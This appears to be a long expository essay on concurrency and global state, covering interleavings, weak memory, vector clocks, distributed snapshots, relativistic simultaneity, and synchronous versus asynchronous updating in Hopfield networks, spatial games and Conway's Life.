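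A single sequence is not enough to recover the partial order, because it doesn't show which events could have swapped places. Pratt (2003), in *Transition and Cancellation in Concurrency and Branching Time*, reviews two ways to supply this information. Mazurkiewicz traces start from a list of independent pairs of actions and treat two sequences as the same if swapping neighbouring independent actions turns one into the other. This fails for a channel that carries two zeros in a row. The first "receive 0" depends on the first "send 0" but not on the second, and the list cannot express that because both sends are the same action. Pomsets (partially ordered multisets) avoid the problem by ordering individual occurrences of actions. Lamport obtains them from a state machine by taking each sequence it generates and deleting the orderings between concurrent occurrences.

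### Actions that turn out to have parts

The theorem is about atomic events, meaning nothing else can happen partway through one. In *Equivalence Notions for Concurrent Systems and Refinement of Actions*, van Glabbeek and Goltz show what can go wrong when an event has parts by comparing a system that runs a and b in parallel with one that chooses between "a then b" and "b then a". Both systems have the sequences ab and ba, so a theory based only on interleavings treats them as equivalent. But if a consists of a₁ followed by a₂, the parallel system can run a₁, b, a₂, while the other cannot because it always finishes one action before starting the next.

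The cache bug can disappear from a model if the modeller treats process 1's whole update as one action and process 2's whole copying job as another. The model then has only orders 1 and 6, as if the program had a lock, and omits the order that leaves the stale value.

Allowing actions to share a step separates the first two systems, since only the parallel one can do a and b together. But Van Glabbeek and Goltz have another example that defeats this repair. One system chooses at the start between two options:

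- do a and c in parallel, then b;
- do a, then b and c in parallel.

A second system has both options and a third, in which c runs alongside the whole chain "a then b". The third option allows the orders abc, acb and cab, and lets c share a step with a or with b, all of which the first two options already allow. But once c is split into c₁ and c₂, only the second system can run c₁, a, b, c₂. In the third option, c is unordered relative to two events that are themselves ordered, just as R was relative to W and C₁.

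Partially ordered runs do better than lists of every possible order. Van Glabbeek and Goltz prove that if two systems have the same set of partially ordered runs, they still do after any action is replaced in both by a finite pattern of smaller ones. Several comparisons that use partial order and also track when a system makes its choices fail this test, but the journal version, *Refinement of actions and equivalence notions for concurrent systems* (van Glabbeek and Goltz, 2001), shows that the two finest comparisons of this kind pass it.

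Lamport accepts that the size of the steps matters, but he leaves that choice to the modeller. In his example, each of N processes adds 1 to a shared number x, which starts at 0. If each addition is one step, x ends at N, but if reading x and writing the new value are separate steps, x can end anywhere from 1 to N, because several processes may read the same old value. He recommends the coarsest steps that are still accurate enough. Modellers can sometimes use a technique called reduction to show that a coarse-grained program is a safe substitute for a fine-grained one.

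This answer works well when someone knows the smallest relevant actions. Pratt objects that users often don't. For example, a firm that keeps its source code secret may present a component as atomic even though its own engineers know the component's parts. He proposes a third value for each event, "in transition", between "not yet happened" and "happened". Two parallel events then have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, while two events that must take turns have only 8, because they can never both be in transition at once.

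Higher-dimensional automata express the same difference geometrically. An ordinary automaton is a graph whose edges are actions, so "a then b, or b then a" is the outline of a square. If a and b can overlap, a higher-dimensional automaton also includes the square's interior. *Non-Hausdorff manifolds over locally ordered spaces via sheaf theory* (2025) describes ordinary automata as the one-dimensional case. A state-based description can therefore represent overlapping actions if the state records that an action is under way, which a list of finished actions doesn't do.

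### Results that fit no order

Shared memory in real computers can produce results that no interleaving of a program's reads and writes explains. In a standard example, the variables x and y both start at 0. Processor 0 writes 1 to x and then reads y, while processor 1 writes 1 to y and then reads x. There are again six interleavings:

| Order of events | Processor 0 reads y as | Processor 1 reads x as |
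|---|---|---|
| write x, read y, write y, read x | 0 | 1 |
| write x, write y, read y, read x | 1 | 1 |
| write x, write y, read x, read y | 1 | 1 |
| write y, write x, read y, read x | 1 | 1 |
| write y, write x, read x, read y | 1 | 1 |
| write y, read x, write x, read y | 1 | 0 |

None of these orders gives two zeros. Yet x86 processors from Intel and AMD can return two zeros, as *x86-TSO* (Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues) explains. Engineers call this behaviour weak or relaxed memory.

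At first this looks like further support for Wentworth, but a partial order of the four events fails too. If processor 0 reads y as 0, its read must come before the write to y. If processor 1 reads x as 0, its read must come before the write to x. Adding each processor's own order gives

write x → read y → write y → read x → write x,

which is a loop. No DAG of these four events can contain it.

The solution is to treat a write as two events, because a processor can put the write in a queue, called a store buffer, and carry on working before it reaches shared memory. Sewell and colleagues therefore define an abstract machine whose state contains the shared memory, one store buffer per hardware thread (a single stream of instructions) and a lock for instructions that need exclusive access. A read takes the newest value for its variable from the thread's own buffer, or the value in memory if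 the buffer has none. The oldest write in a buffer may move to memory whenever no other thread holds the lock.

The two zeros now have an ordinary history:

1. Processor 0 puts "x = 1" in its buffer.
2. Processor 1 puts "y = 1" in its buffer.
3. Processor 0 reads y from memory and gets 0.
4. Processor 1 reads x from memory and gets 0.
5. The write to x reaches memory.
6. The write to y reaches memory.

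With six events instead of four, the program has 80 interleavings, and 18 of them give two zeros. The model again has one state and one sequence.

The repair depends on knowing what to add to the state, and the program's text does not mention store buffers. Sewell and colleagues had earlier built a model from the manufacturers' written principles, and it ruled out a result that an Intel Core 2 Duo produces. *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025) contrasts step-by-step models, such as the one with store buffers, with axiomatic models, which deliberately omit hardware details. Lamport finds axioms like these extremely hard to reason from, because nobody can run them in their head as they can a state machine. For x86, Sewell and colleagues give an axiomatic version of their model and prove it equivalent to the abstract machine. They also prove that programs without data races behave as if the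 buffers did not exist, so most programmers can keep thinking in terms of simple interleavings.

### Trillions of orders

Three processes that take ten steps each have 30!/(10!)³ interleavings, or about 5.55 trillion. The partial order of the same thirty events is three chains of ten. If the defence required writing out every sequence, it would fail for all but tiny systems.

A state machine doesn't require listing every possible order. Each of the three processes is at one of 11 positions in its program, which makes 1,331 combinations, multiplied by the number of values the variables can take. That number still grows quickly as processes are added, and Lamport says that model checkers can examine every possible execution only for small instances.

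Proofs can avoid the growth altogether. In the program where N processes each add 1 to x by a separate read and write, neither x nor any value that a process has read but not yet used ever exceeds the number of finished processes. This is true at the start, when everything is 0. A read keeps it true because it only copies x. A write also keeps it true, because it sets x to at most one more than the old number of finished processes and raises that number by one. So x never exceeds N. Fifteen processes have about 8 × 10²⁷ interleavings, and checking these two kinds of step covers them all. The proof that the thermostat keeps its room within range for ever was easy for the same reason.

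### What the scheduler leaves undecided

The defence works for questions about what can and cannot happen, once the state and the steps are fine-grained enough. But an agent that maximises expected utility also needs to know how likely each outcome is. The transition function of a Markov decision process gives these probabilities, whereas Lamport's relation N gives only the possible steps. The missing probabilities have to come from the scheduler.

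The cache example shows how much the probabilities of the orders matter. The cache ends up wrong only after order 4, which has probability 1/6 if all six orders are equally likely. If the scheduler tosses a fair coin whenever both processes have steps left, orders 1 and 6 each have probability 1/4 and the other four, including order 4, each have 1/8. A scheduler that always runs process 1 to the end first never causes the bug, and a hostile one always does. Suppose a stale cache causes a loss of 7 units and a lock that prevents it causes a loss of 1. The expected loss without the lock is 7/6 when the orders are equally likely and 7/8 under the coin-tossing scheduler, so the lock is worth using only in the first case, even though the same six orders are possible in both.

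Counting the possible orders is a poor guide to how likely each result is. Sewell and colleagues ran a variant of the two-zeros program with an extra write in the middle of each thread. They saw the unusual result on only one machine, 4 times in 3.2 billion runs. The probabilities can also change even if the program stays the same. Lamport notes that a concurrent program may run correctly for years and then start failing often because of new hardware or other programs on the same computer. For this reason, he wants proofs that cover every execution, and he says his theory is not meant for average properties.

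His theory instead uses a fairness condition, which typically requires any step that stays possible to happen eventually. Without such a condition, a scheduler could ignore process 2 forever. The condition is enough to prove that process 2 eventually writes to the cache, but the proof gives no deadline or probability. Expected utility is therefore still undefined, unless every fair run has the same utility. A modeller could rank actions by their worst outcome over all fair schedulers, but this is a different decision rule from maximising expected utility.

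Discounting causes a further difficulty. The Bellman equation multiplies a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay, and in an interleaving, other processes' steps count too. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives after two of the agent's own steps is worth 0.81 of its undiscounted value. If an unrelated process takes ten steps in the meantime, this falls to 0.28, although nothing that matters to the agent has changed. Lamport's logic ignores stuttering steps, but a discounted sum counts them. The modeller can discount by elapsed time instead, but must then add a clock to the state and specify how long each step takes.

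A sequence of states also may not show which part of the system acted. Lamport's example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. Starting from 12 and 16, it goes through (12, 16), (12, 4), (8, 4) and (4, 4). The sequence is the same whether one process does all the subtractions or two processes each update one of the numbers, so Lamport counts the two versions as one algorithm. This is sensible for judging whether the answer is correct, but separating an agent from its environment requires labeling each step with the part that took it.

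Adding labels and probabilities to the model does not give an agent access to the model's state. Pratt calls the assumption behind a single sequence "sequential observation", the idea that one referee can settle every dispute about what came first. He objects that the referee may be overwhelmed with requests or may rule too late to be useful. The modeller can act as referee after the run and write down the state at every step, but an agent whose parts run on separate machines has to act during the run, when there may be no part that knows the state.

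## What a global state is without a shared clock

Processes that share neither a clock nor memory get information about one another only through messages, and a message describes its sender as it was when it sent the message. To write down "the state now" for such a system, a modeller first has to choose which moment in each process counts as "now".

### Two pairs of bank balances

Suppose branch A of a bank holds an account with 100 and branch B holds one with 50. A transfers 30 to B by deducting the money and sending a message, and B adds the money when the message arrives. An auditor asks both branches for their balances, and the two requests arrive at different times.

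If A answers after sending the message and B answers before receiving it, the balances are 70 and 50, which total 120. This is a possible state in which the missing 30 is in transit, so a complete description has to include the message as well as the two accounts. If A answers before sending and B answers after receiving, the balances are 100 and 80, which total 180. No possible state has these balances, because B can reach 80 only after A has dropped to 70.

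A **cut** of a run consists of each process's events up to some point. It is a **consistent cut** if it contains every event that happened before any event in the cut, so it never includes the receipt of a message without its sending. Of the auditor's two pairs of readings, only the first corresponds to a consistent cut. Each consistent cut defines a global state, which consists of each process's state after its last event in the cut, plus all messages sent but not yet received.

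Inconsistent readings can cause false alarms. Babaoğlu and Marzullo (1993), in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, describe three server processes that sometimes send each other requests and wait for a reply after each one. A monitoring process asks all three for their states. Their answers suggest that process 1 is waiting for process 3, process 3 for process 2, and process 2 for process 1, which would be a deadlock, in which none of them can ever proceed. But the system is never deadlocked. Process 1 answered the monitor before sending a request to process 3, and process 3 answered after receiving that request. Asking more often would make the answers more recent but wouldn't guarantee that they were consistent with each other.

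### Vector clocks

The monitor could have detected the mismatch if each answer had shown which events in the other processes it depended on. A single logical clock can't show this, since a lower count doesn't imply that one event could have affected another. In 1988, Fidge's *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering* replaced the single count with a list of counts, one for each process. Friedemann Mattern independently had the same idea, and the lists are now called **vector clocks**.

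In Babaoğlu and Marzullo's version, all counts start at zero and each process follows three rules:

1. For an internal event or the sending of a message, add 1 to your own count.
2. Attach your whole list to every message you send.
3. When you receive a message, raise each of your counts to the sender's count wherever the sender's is higher, then add 1 to your own.

One event happened before another exactly when no entry in its list is higher than the matching entry in the other's list and at least one entry is lower. If each list has an entry higher than the matching one in the other, the events are concurrent.

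To see the rule at work, let branch B also send 10 to branch A, before A's 30 has arrived. With A's count written first, the four events get these lists:

| Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|
| A sends 30 | [1, 0] |
| B sends 10 | [0, 1] |
| A receives 10 | [2, 1] |
| B receives 30 | [1, 2] |

A's send happened before B's receipt, because [1, 0] equals [1, 2] in the first place and is lower in the second. The two sends are concurrent, because [1, 0] is higher in the first place and [0, 1] is higher in the second. The two receipts are concurrent for the same reason.

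The lists also give a test for consistent cuts. A cut is consistent if, in the list of each process's last included event, no count for another process is higher than the number of that process's events in the cut. A cut that includes both of B's events and none of A's fails, because B's last event has the list [1, 2] and so depends on one event of A. With this cut, the auditor would have read balances of 100 and 70, for a total of 170.

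Fidge wanted to preserve the whole partial order because it determines every consistent "slice", as he calls it, of the program's global state.

The test is reliable only if the list of channels includes every path by which one process can influence another. Babaoğlu and Marzullo give the example of a steam pipe watched by two sensors that report to a controller. The pipe bursts at the first sensor, and a few seconds later the second sensor, further along, detects a drop in pressure. The second report arrives first, so the controller turns up the heat. When the report of the burst arrives, the controller wrongly concludes that the extra heat caused the burst. The two reports have concurrent vector clocks because the influence travelled through the steam and not through a message. An agent constantly acts on its surroundings and senses the results, so anyone modelling an agent with these tools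 has to treat the environment as one of the processes or rely on real clocks.

### Taking a snapshot

Vector clocks can check whether a set of readings is consistent. Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) showed how processes can collect a consistent set without stopping their work. The algorithm needs channels that deliver every message eventually and in the order sent. It uses a special message, the marker, which does not affect the ordinary computation.

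- A process that starts the snapshot records its own state and sends a marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
- A process that receives its first marker does the same if it hasn't yet recorded its state. It also records the channel that brought the marker as empty.
- On every other incoming channel, a process records the messages that arrive after it has recorded its own state and before the marker arrives on that channel.

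When a marker has arrived on every channel, the processes send their records to whoever is assembling the snapshot. For the bank, one run with both transfers goes like this:

1. A records its balance as 100 and sends B a marker.
2. A sends 30 to B, which leaves A with 70.
3. B sends 10 to A, which leaves B with 40.
4. A receives the 10 and now has 80.
5. A's marker reaches B. B records its balance as 40 and the channel from A as empty, then sends A a marker.
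6. B receives the 30 and now has 70.
7. B's marker reaches A. A records that the channel from B contained 10.

The snapshot shows 100 at A, 40 at B and 10 on its way to A, which adds up to the correct total of 150. But A never had 100 while B had 40 in this run, because A sent its money before B did.

Chandy and Lamport prove that the recorded state is nevertheless a possible one, in the sense that the system could have gone from its state at the start of the snapshot to the recorded state, and from there to its actual state at the end. Their proof reorders the events of the run. Call an event early if it occurs before its own process records its state, and late otherwise. Suppose a late event comes immediately before an early one. They must belong to different processes, because everything that follows a late event in the same process is also late. The early event also can't be the receipt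 of a message sent by the late event, because the marker would have arrived ahead of that message and made the receipt late too. So neither event depends on the other, and swapping them gives another possible run with the same states before and after the pair. Repeated swaps put all the early events first, and the state that follows them is the recorded one.

In the bank's run, the only early event is B sending 10, which happens just after A sends 30. Swapping these two events produces a run in which B sends first, and that run passes through the recorded state.

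A recorded state that may never have occurred is still useful for detecting **stable properties**, which stay true once they become true, such as a deadlock that nobody intervenes to break. If the recorded state is deadlocked, so is the state at the end of the snapshot, because the system can get there from the recorded state. If the recorded state is not deadlocked, the system was not deadlocked when the snapshot began, but a deadlock may have formed since.

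### The lattice of possible states

Consider two independent processes that take two steps each and never exchange a message. Each can have taken zero, one or two steps, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 consistent cuts and therefore nine global states. A complete run starts with neither process having moved and ends with both finished. It advances one process at a time, and there are 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 ways to do so. (The cache program also has six interleavings, but 14 states, because its processes share memory.)

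Messages remove some of these states. In the bank with two transfers, A can't have finished before B has sent its 10, and B can't have finished before A has sent its 30. That rules out two of the nine combinations:

| Events completed by A, B | A's balance | B's balance | On its way to B | On its way to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100 | 50 | – | – |
| 1, 0 | 70 | 50 | 30 | – |
| 0, 1 | 100 | 40 | – | 10 |
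| 1, 1 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2, 1 | 80 | 40 | 30 | – |
| 1, 2 | 70 | 70 | – | 10 |
| 2, 2 | 80 | 70 | – | – |

Every row adds up to 150. Four paths lead from the top row to the bottom row. The run went through the second row, but the snapshot recorded the third.

The consistent cuts of a run form a **lattice**. For any two of them, the union is the smallest consistent cut that contains both, and the intersection is the largest one that both contain. The union and intersection are consistent because a consistent cut that contains an event also contains everything that happened before it. For the rows 1, 0 and 0, 1, the union is 1, 1 and the intersection is 0, 0.

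A state-update model with one numbered sequence of states selects one path through the lattice. This may be the path the system actually took, and an observer with a good enough clock could confirm the order it gives to events at separate machines. But Babaoğlu and Marzullo point out that nobody inside an asynchronous system can identify the actual path.

They therefore distinguish two kinds of claim about a run. A condition *possibly* held if it is true somewhere on at least one path, and it *definitely* held if every path passes through a state where it is true. In the bank, A possibly had exactly 60 more than B, which is true only in the third row. A snapshot could report this gap even though it never occurred. Both transfers were definitely in transit at once, because all four paths go through the fourth row. Claims that a condition definitely held don't depend on which path the modeller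 chooses.

### Slices of spacetime

So far, events at separate machines could have a physical order that the machines cannot discover. According to special relativity, some events have no such order. Two events are *spacelike-separated* if they are too far apart for light to get from either one to the other, and observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two such events came first.

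Suppose that one lamp flashes and another flashes a second later at a distance of two light-seconds, which is how far light travels in two seconds. For an observer who moves in the direction from the first lamp to the second at a fraction v of the speed of light, the time between the flashes is

t′ = (1 − 2v) / √(1 − v²) seconds.

The flashes are simultaneous for an observer moving at half the speed of light, but for one moving at 0.8 of the speed of light, the second lamp flashes a second before the first.

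This affects the snapshot that recorded a state the bank was never in. If the branches are 1,000 km apart and A sends its money less than 3.3 milliseconds before B does, neither sending can influence the other. Some observers will find that B sent first, and for them the bank did pass through the recorded state. If A sends its money a full second before B does, all observers agree that the state never occurred. The cut is still consistent, because no message from A reached B in that second.

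Physicists can define a global state without a shared clock. In the textbook chapter *Causality* (Physics LibreTexts), Benjamin Crowell discusses Laplace's claim that an intelligence which knew all forces and positions at "one instant" could calculate the whole past and future. Relativity has no instant that is the same for everyone, but physicists can instead specify the initial conditions on a three-dimensional surface whose events are all spacelike-separated from one another.

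The surface has to be a **Cauchy surface**, which *Lectures on Faster-than-Light Travel and Time Travel* (2019) defines, roughly, as a slice from which one can predict and retrodict what happens in all of spacetime. Every particle or light ray has to cross it. In the flat spacetime of special relativity, all events with the same time coordinate for some unaccelerated observer form such a slice. Being spacelike isn't enough, and *A Flash-Based Relativistic Collapse Model for Quantum Fields* (2026) gives a hyperboloid as a counterexample. In one dimension of space, with the speed of light equal to 1, one such curve is t = √(1 + x²). A light ray that leaves the origin along x = t gets ever closer to this curve without touching it, so data on the curve would omit whatever the ray carries.

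Where Cauchy surfaces exist, they support an update rule. *Functional evolution of free quantum fields* (Torre and Varadarajan, 1998) describes this rule for a classical field that obeys a simple wave equation. The state on a Cauchy surface, or slice, consists of the field's value at each point and its rate of change perpendicular to the slice. To get from one slice to another, one uses the state on the first to solve the equation throughout spacetime, then reads off the state on the second. The slices may be curved, and each state on the first corresponds to exactly one on the second.

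The modeller can fill spacetime with a stack of such slices and label them with a time t, but there are usually many ways to do this, as nLab's encyclopedia entry *Cauchy surface* notes. Some spacetimes have no Cauchy surfaces. Torre and Varadarajan point out that no single time parameter can cover every slice, because a slice can move forward by any amount in one region while staying fixed in another. The discrete counterpart is advancing one process in the lattice while the other waits.

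Torre and Varadarajan prove that in flat spacetimes of more than two dimensions, including time, a quantum field's evolution between arbitrary curved slices can't in general be a unitary transformation on the usual space of states. Unitary transformations are the standard kind of update in quantum mechanics. Evolution between the constant-time slices of a single unaccelerated observer is unaffected. Evolution between arbitrary slices does work in a more abstract formulation, which defines a state by the average values it gives to measurable quantities. *Einstein causality of quantum measurements in the Tomonaga-Schwinger picture* (2025) accepts the restriction and limits its own rule for updating states after measurements to spacetimes where slice-by-slice evolution is valid.

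### Processors as worldlines

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Mennen proposed modeling parallel computing with special relativity. Each processor follows its own worldline, which is an object's path through spacetime. The points where one processor sends and detects signals are spacelike-separated from the points where the others do. The database follows an unknown worldline, broadcasts its contents continuously, and changes them when it receives an instruction. Mennen expected the possible outcomes to match those of the parallel program, and inferred that intuitions about time that are consistent with special relativity should also be safe for computation.

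The proposal needs one correction. If process 2 detects the database's broadcast at a point spacelike-separated from process 1's write, the write can't have influenced what process 2 detects, so it would always read the old value, "foo". The model works if a read consists of a request and a later reply, and only the request has to be spacelike-separated from the write.

The two processes are four light-seconds apart, and each sends its instruction to the database at time 0. If the database is one light-second from process 1, process 1's write arrives after one second and process 2's read request after three, so process 2 gets "bar". If the database is one light-second from process 2, the read request arrives first and process 2 gets "foo". Observers may disagree about which process sent its instruction first, but they all agree on the order of arrival, because both arrivals lie on the database's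 worldline.

The events on the processors' worldlines that come before any given Cauchy surface form a consistent cut, because no message can travel from the later side of the surface to the earlier one. Not every consistent cut comes from a Cauchy surface, as the example of the bank with the one-second gap shows.

### What one part can find out

A modeller describing a system from outside can therefore always define a global state by choosing a consistent cut or, where spacetime allows it, a slice. Whichever they choose, the system's parts generally can't consult that state while they run.

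*Classical uncertainty in predicting the future* (Düztaş, 2018) illustrates a physical limit on prediction with a particle falling in a gravitational field. An observer with a perfect theory predicts where the particle will be, but gamma rays from a distant galaxy knock it off course before it gets there. Although the rays set out long ago, none of their effects could have reached the observer in time for the prediction. Düztaş concludes that no observer can ever have all the data on a Cauchy surface.

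That claim is slightly too strong. Lesourd (2021), in *Observations and predictions from past lightcones*, proves that in some universes of finite spatial extent, signals from every point of an early slice eventually reach a single observer. Düztaş's argument assumes that some event before the slice can affect the future event without being visible to the observer, but in these universes no such event exists for a late enough observer. That observer could in principle calculate everything else from the old slice. *Asymptotic Structure and Bondi-Metzner-Sachs group in General Relativity* (2018) makes the more careful claim that knowledge of a whole surface is impossible "in most cases".

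Computers reach the limit much sooner, because their messages are slow and they have no complete theory from which to calculate each other's behaviour. A vector clock's entries for other processes may be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Fidge observes that two processes have up-to-date information about each other only during a synchronous exchange, which counts as a single event shared by both. A finished snapshot also describes the past. Two monitors watching the same run may assemble different global states, each consistent, and respond in conflicting ways. Babaoğlu and Marzullo call this the "relativistic effect" of distributed computing.

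A process can find out whether a condition currently holds, but Babaoğlu and Marzullo note that this requires delaying other processes. For branch A to act on the fact that B has 40, B has to stop making and accepting transfers until A has finished.

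## How the outcome depends on who updates when

To predict what a system will do, a modeller needs to know which parts update when, as well as the global state and the rule each part follows. For example, two cells that copy each other, starting from 0 and 1, swap values forever if they update together but settle on a shared value if they update one at a time.

Two cells update together when both read before either writes. If we count reading and writing as separate steps, the cells' four steps can happen in six orders. In four of these, both reads come before both writes, and the cells swap values. In the other two, one cell finishes before the other starts, and the cells end up equal. A synchronous update is therefore one kind of schedule among several, and a modeller who chooses it makes an assumption about the system.

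A schedule can also lie between the extremes. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (Fatès, 2014) describes a scheme in which each cell updates with probability α, called the synchrony rate, at every step and otherwise keeps its value. The copying cells settle as soon as exactly one of them updates, which has probability 2α(1 − α) at each step. With α = 0.99 they take about 50 steps on average to settle, but with α = 1 they never do. A perfectly synchronous model can therefore be badly wrong about the long-run behavior of a system that is 99% synchronous.

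The schedule matters when the system has not yet come to rest and parts affect what other parts read. If no part would change its value in a given state, the system stays in that state whichever parts update next. Fatès points out that if two cells' neighbourhoods have no cell in common, it makes no difference which of the two updates first or whether they update at once.

### Networks and games that come to rest

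A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982 as a model of memory, is a larger version of the copying cells. Each unit has the value +1 or −1, and each pair of units i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ that is the same in both directions. When a unit updates, it multiplies each other unit's value by the weight between them, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new value, or keeps its current value if the total is zero. The network's memories are states that no unit's update would change.

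If units update one at a time, the network always comes to rest. To prove this, define the energy of a state as

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where sᵢ is the value of unit i and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose a unit's total is h and the unit changes its value to match the sign of h. The terms that involve this unit then go from +|h| to −|h|, and no other term changes, so the energy falls by 2|h|. Every change lowers the energy, and a finite network has only finitely many states, so the changes have to stop.

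The proof fails if the units update at the same time. Two units joined by a weight of 1 behave like the copying cells described earlier. If their values are +1 and −1, the energy is 1. A change by either unit alone would lower the energy to −1, but when both change, the values become −1 and +1 and the energy is still 1.

A synchronous Hopfield network eventually either comes to rest or alternates between two states, provided no unit's total is ever exactly zero. The proof uses two copies of the network, A and B. Each unit is connected to the units in the other copy, with the original weights, and to none in its own. A starts with the network's values at step 0, and B starts with those at step 1. Updating all of A then produces the values at step 2, updating all of B produces those at step 3, and so on. Units in the same copy don't affect each other, so updating them together gives the same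 result as updating them one at a time, and the energy proof applies. Both copies therefore eventually stop changing, which means the original network settles into one state at even steps and one, possibly the same, at odd steps.

The same argument applies to many games. Suppose one friend is at a café and another is at a library. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both are at the café, 1 if both are at the library and 0 if they are apart. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff if the other player stays put. If both friends always make their best responses at the same time, they keep swapping places and never meet. If the friend at the library moves first, they meet at the café and get 2 each. If the friend at the café moves first, they meet at the library and get 1 each, and neither can then do better by moving alone.

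The friends' shared payoff corresponds to the energy with its sign reversed. It rises whenever one friend switches to a best response while the other stays put. The endless swapping also depends on a rule that ignores the past, because real friends would soon notice that they kept missing each other.

Updating in turn does not always lead to a stable state. Suppose two players each choose between two options, and one wants to match the other while the other wants to differ. No pair of choices satisfies both, so they cycle through the same four pairs forever, whether they respond together or alternately. Under random updating they still follow this loop, but without a regular period, although Fatès says that cycles no longer exist in that case.

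### The dispute over the spatial prisoner's dilemma

The best-known argument about synchronous updating concerns the evolution of cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May reported that cooperators could survive among defectors if the players were placed on a grid and played only against their neighbours.

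*Evolutionary Dynamics* (Nowak, 2006) describes a version of the model in which each player plays against each of its eight neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get practically nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets b, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Each player adds up its payoffs and then adopts the strategy of whoever scored highest among itself and its neighbours. All players update at the same time.

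A defector at the corner of a large square block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5b, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 8. The block therefore grows at its corners if 5b is more than 8, or b is above 1.6. A defector on a straight edge has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3b, while the cooperators facing it score 5, so it switches to cooperation if b is below about 1.67. Between these two values of b, defectors gain ground at corners and lose it along straight edges. The pattern keeps changing, but from most starting points about 30% of the players are cooperators.

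In the version that caused the dispute, each player also plays against itself. This adds 1 to every cooperator's score, so the conditions become 5b > 9 and 3b < 6, and both sides can grow when b is between 1.8 and 2.

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance ran this game on a 99 by 99 grid of players, with one defector at the centre and cooperators everywhere else. With synchronous updating, they got Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern of cooperators and defectors after 217 generations. They then let at most one player update at a time, using current scores and keeping the average number of updates per generation the same. Every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. They report that this always happened if the grid started with at least one defector.

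Nowak explains such effects by arguing that random updating disturbs the straight lines between cooperators and defectors, and that irregular boundaries favour defectors. We can check this on a long straight edge in the version without self-play, with b = 1.65. The defectors on the edge score 4.95 and the cooperators facing them score 5. If everyone updates together, the whole row of defectors switches to cooperating, and the edge moves forward and stays straight. If one defector switches alone, it has only three cooperating neighbours and scores 3. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours and score 6.6, while the best-scoring cooperators next to them score 6. Those defectors would therefore not switch if they updated next, and if the lone cooperator updates next, it goes back to defecting.

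According to Saif and Gade's *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), a 1994 reply by Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer showed that cooperation also survives asynchronous updating for some values of b. It also showed that synchronous and asynchronous updating give similar results for some values but different results for b between 1.8 and 2. In an example from Nowak's book, without self-play and with b = 1.59, players update one at a time and a block of nine cooperators spreads into a population of defectors. A defector with five cooperating neighbours scores 7.95, slightly less than the 8 scored by a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours.

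Huberman and Glance therefore showed that a striking result depended on a shared clock, and the reply showed that cooperation on a grid does not need one in general. The result in the disputed range is also fragile. Saif and Gade set b to 1.83 and let each player update with a fixed probability at every step. Cooperators survived only if that probability was at least about 0.9. Below that, everyone eventually defected. The long-run share of cooperators jumped from zero at the threshold instead of rising gradually.

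The two sides also disagreed about which schedule is realistic. Huberman and Glance argued that social systems rarely have a global clock that makes everyone act at the same time. Nowak and his co-authors answered that many organisms interact during one phase and reproduce during another, so discrete generations suit them. *Evolutionary games on graphs* also gives seasons and separated generations as reasons to use synchronous updating.

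Updating one player at a time is an assumption too. Its defenders argue that time is continuous, so two changes almost never happen at the same moment and only their order matters. Fatès replies that this holds only if each change takes practically no time. If players take a while to decide, several may observe the same situation before any of them acts. Huberman and Glance tested something close to this with players who updated one at a time but used old scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived.

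*Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a later survey of many games, calls an effect of synchrony "the exception rather than the rule", which suggests that the dispute concerned an unusual case. Under the replicator rule, in which a player may copy a better-scoring neighbour with a probability that depends on the difference in scores, the two schedules give virtually identical results. When players always copy the highest scorer, the results differ mainly in one region of the possible payoffs, which includes Huberman and Glance's game. The effect of the schedule therefore depends on how the parts respond to each other, and a modeller can't assume that it will be large or small.

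### Life without a clock

Conway's Life is a cellular automaton in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive and otherwise dies.

Three live cells in a row are called a blinker. In the usual synchronous version, the two end cells die while the cells above and below the middle one come alive. The row becomes a column, and one step later it becomes a row again. This alternation depends on all four changes happening together. If cells instead update one at a time in random order, any of the four changes is equally likely to come first. If an end cell dies first, the two remaining live cells have only one live neighbour each and no dead cell has three, so the pattern dies out. If the cell above or below the middle comes alive first, the four live cells form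 a T. Each has enough live neighbours to survive, so the next change has to be a birth.

In *Perturbing the Topology of the Game of Life Increases its Robustness*, Fatès and Morvan ran Life on a whole grid with different synchrony rates. At high rates, a random start leads to a mostly empty grid, as in the synchronous version. At lower rates, live cells spread in a labyrinth-like pattern that fills the grid. Hendrik Blok and Birger Bergersen had earlier put the threshold between these two behaviors at a synchrony rate of about 0.91. As the rate falls below the threshold, the density of live cells rises gradually, unlike the share of cooperators in Saif and Gade's game.

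The labyrinth can grow from as few as three live cells. Fatès and Morvan placed every possible three-by-three pattern in an empty grid and ran each one 1,000 times with a synchrony rate of 0.5. Patterns with fewer than three live cells always died out. A labyrinth grew in 1.3% of runs on average from patterns with three live cells, and in 41% from the full block of nine.

Experiments on small grids can be misleading. Hugues Bersini and Vincent Detours found that asynchronous Life froze into a fixed labyrinth, and concluded that asynchrony makes the system more stable. Their grids were no larger than 20 by 20, and Fatès reports that later work on larger grids did not support this conclusion. The effect of asynchrony also depends on the regularity of the grid. When Fatès and Morvan removed a tenth of the links between cells at random, the synchrony rate no longer had a visible effect on the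 density.

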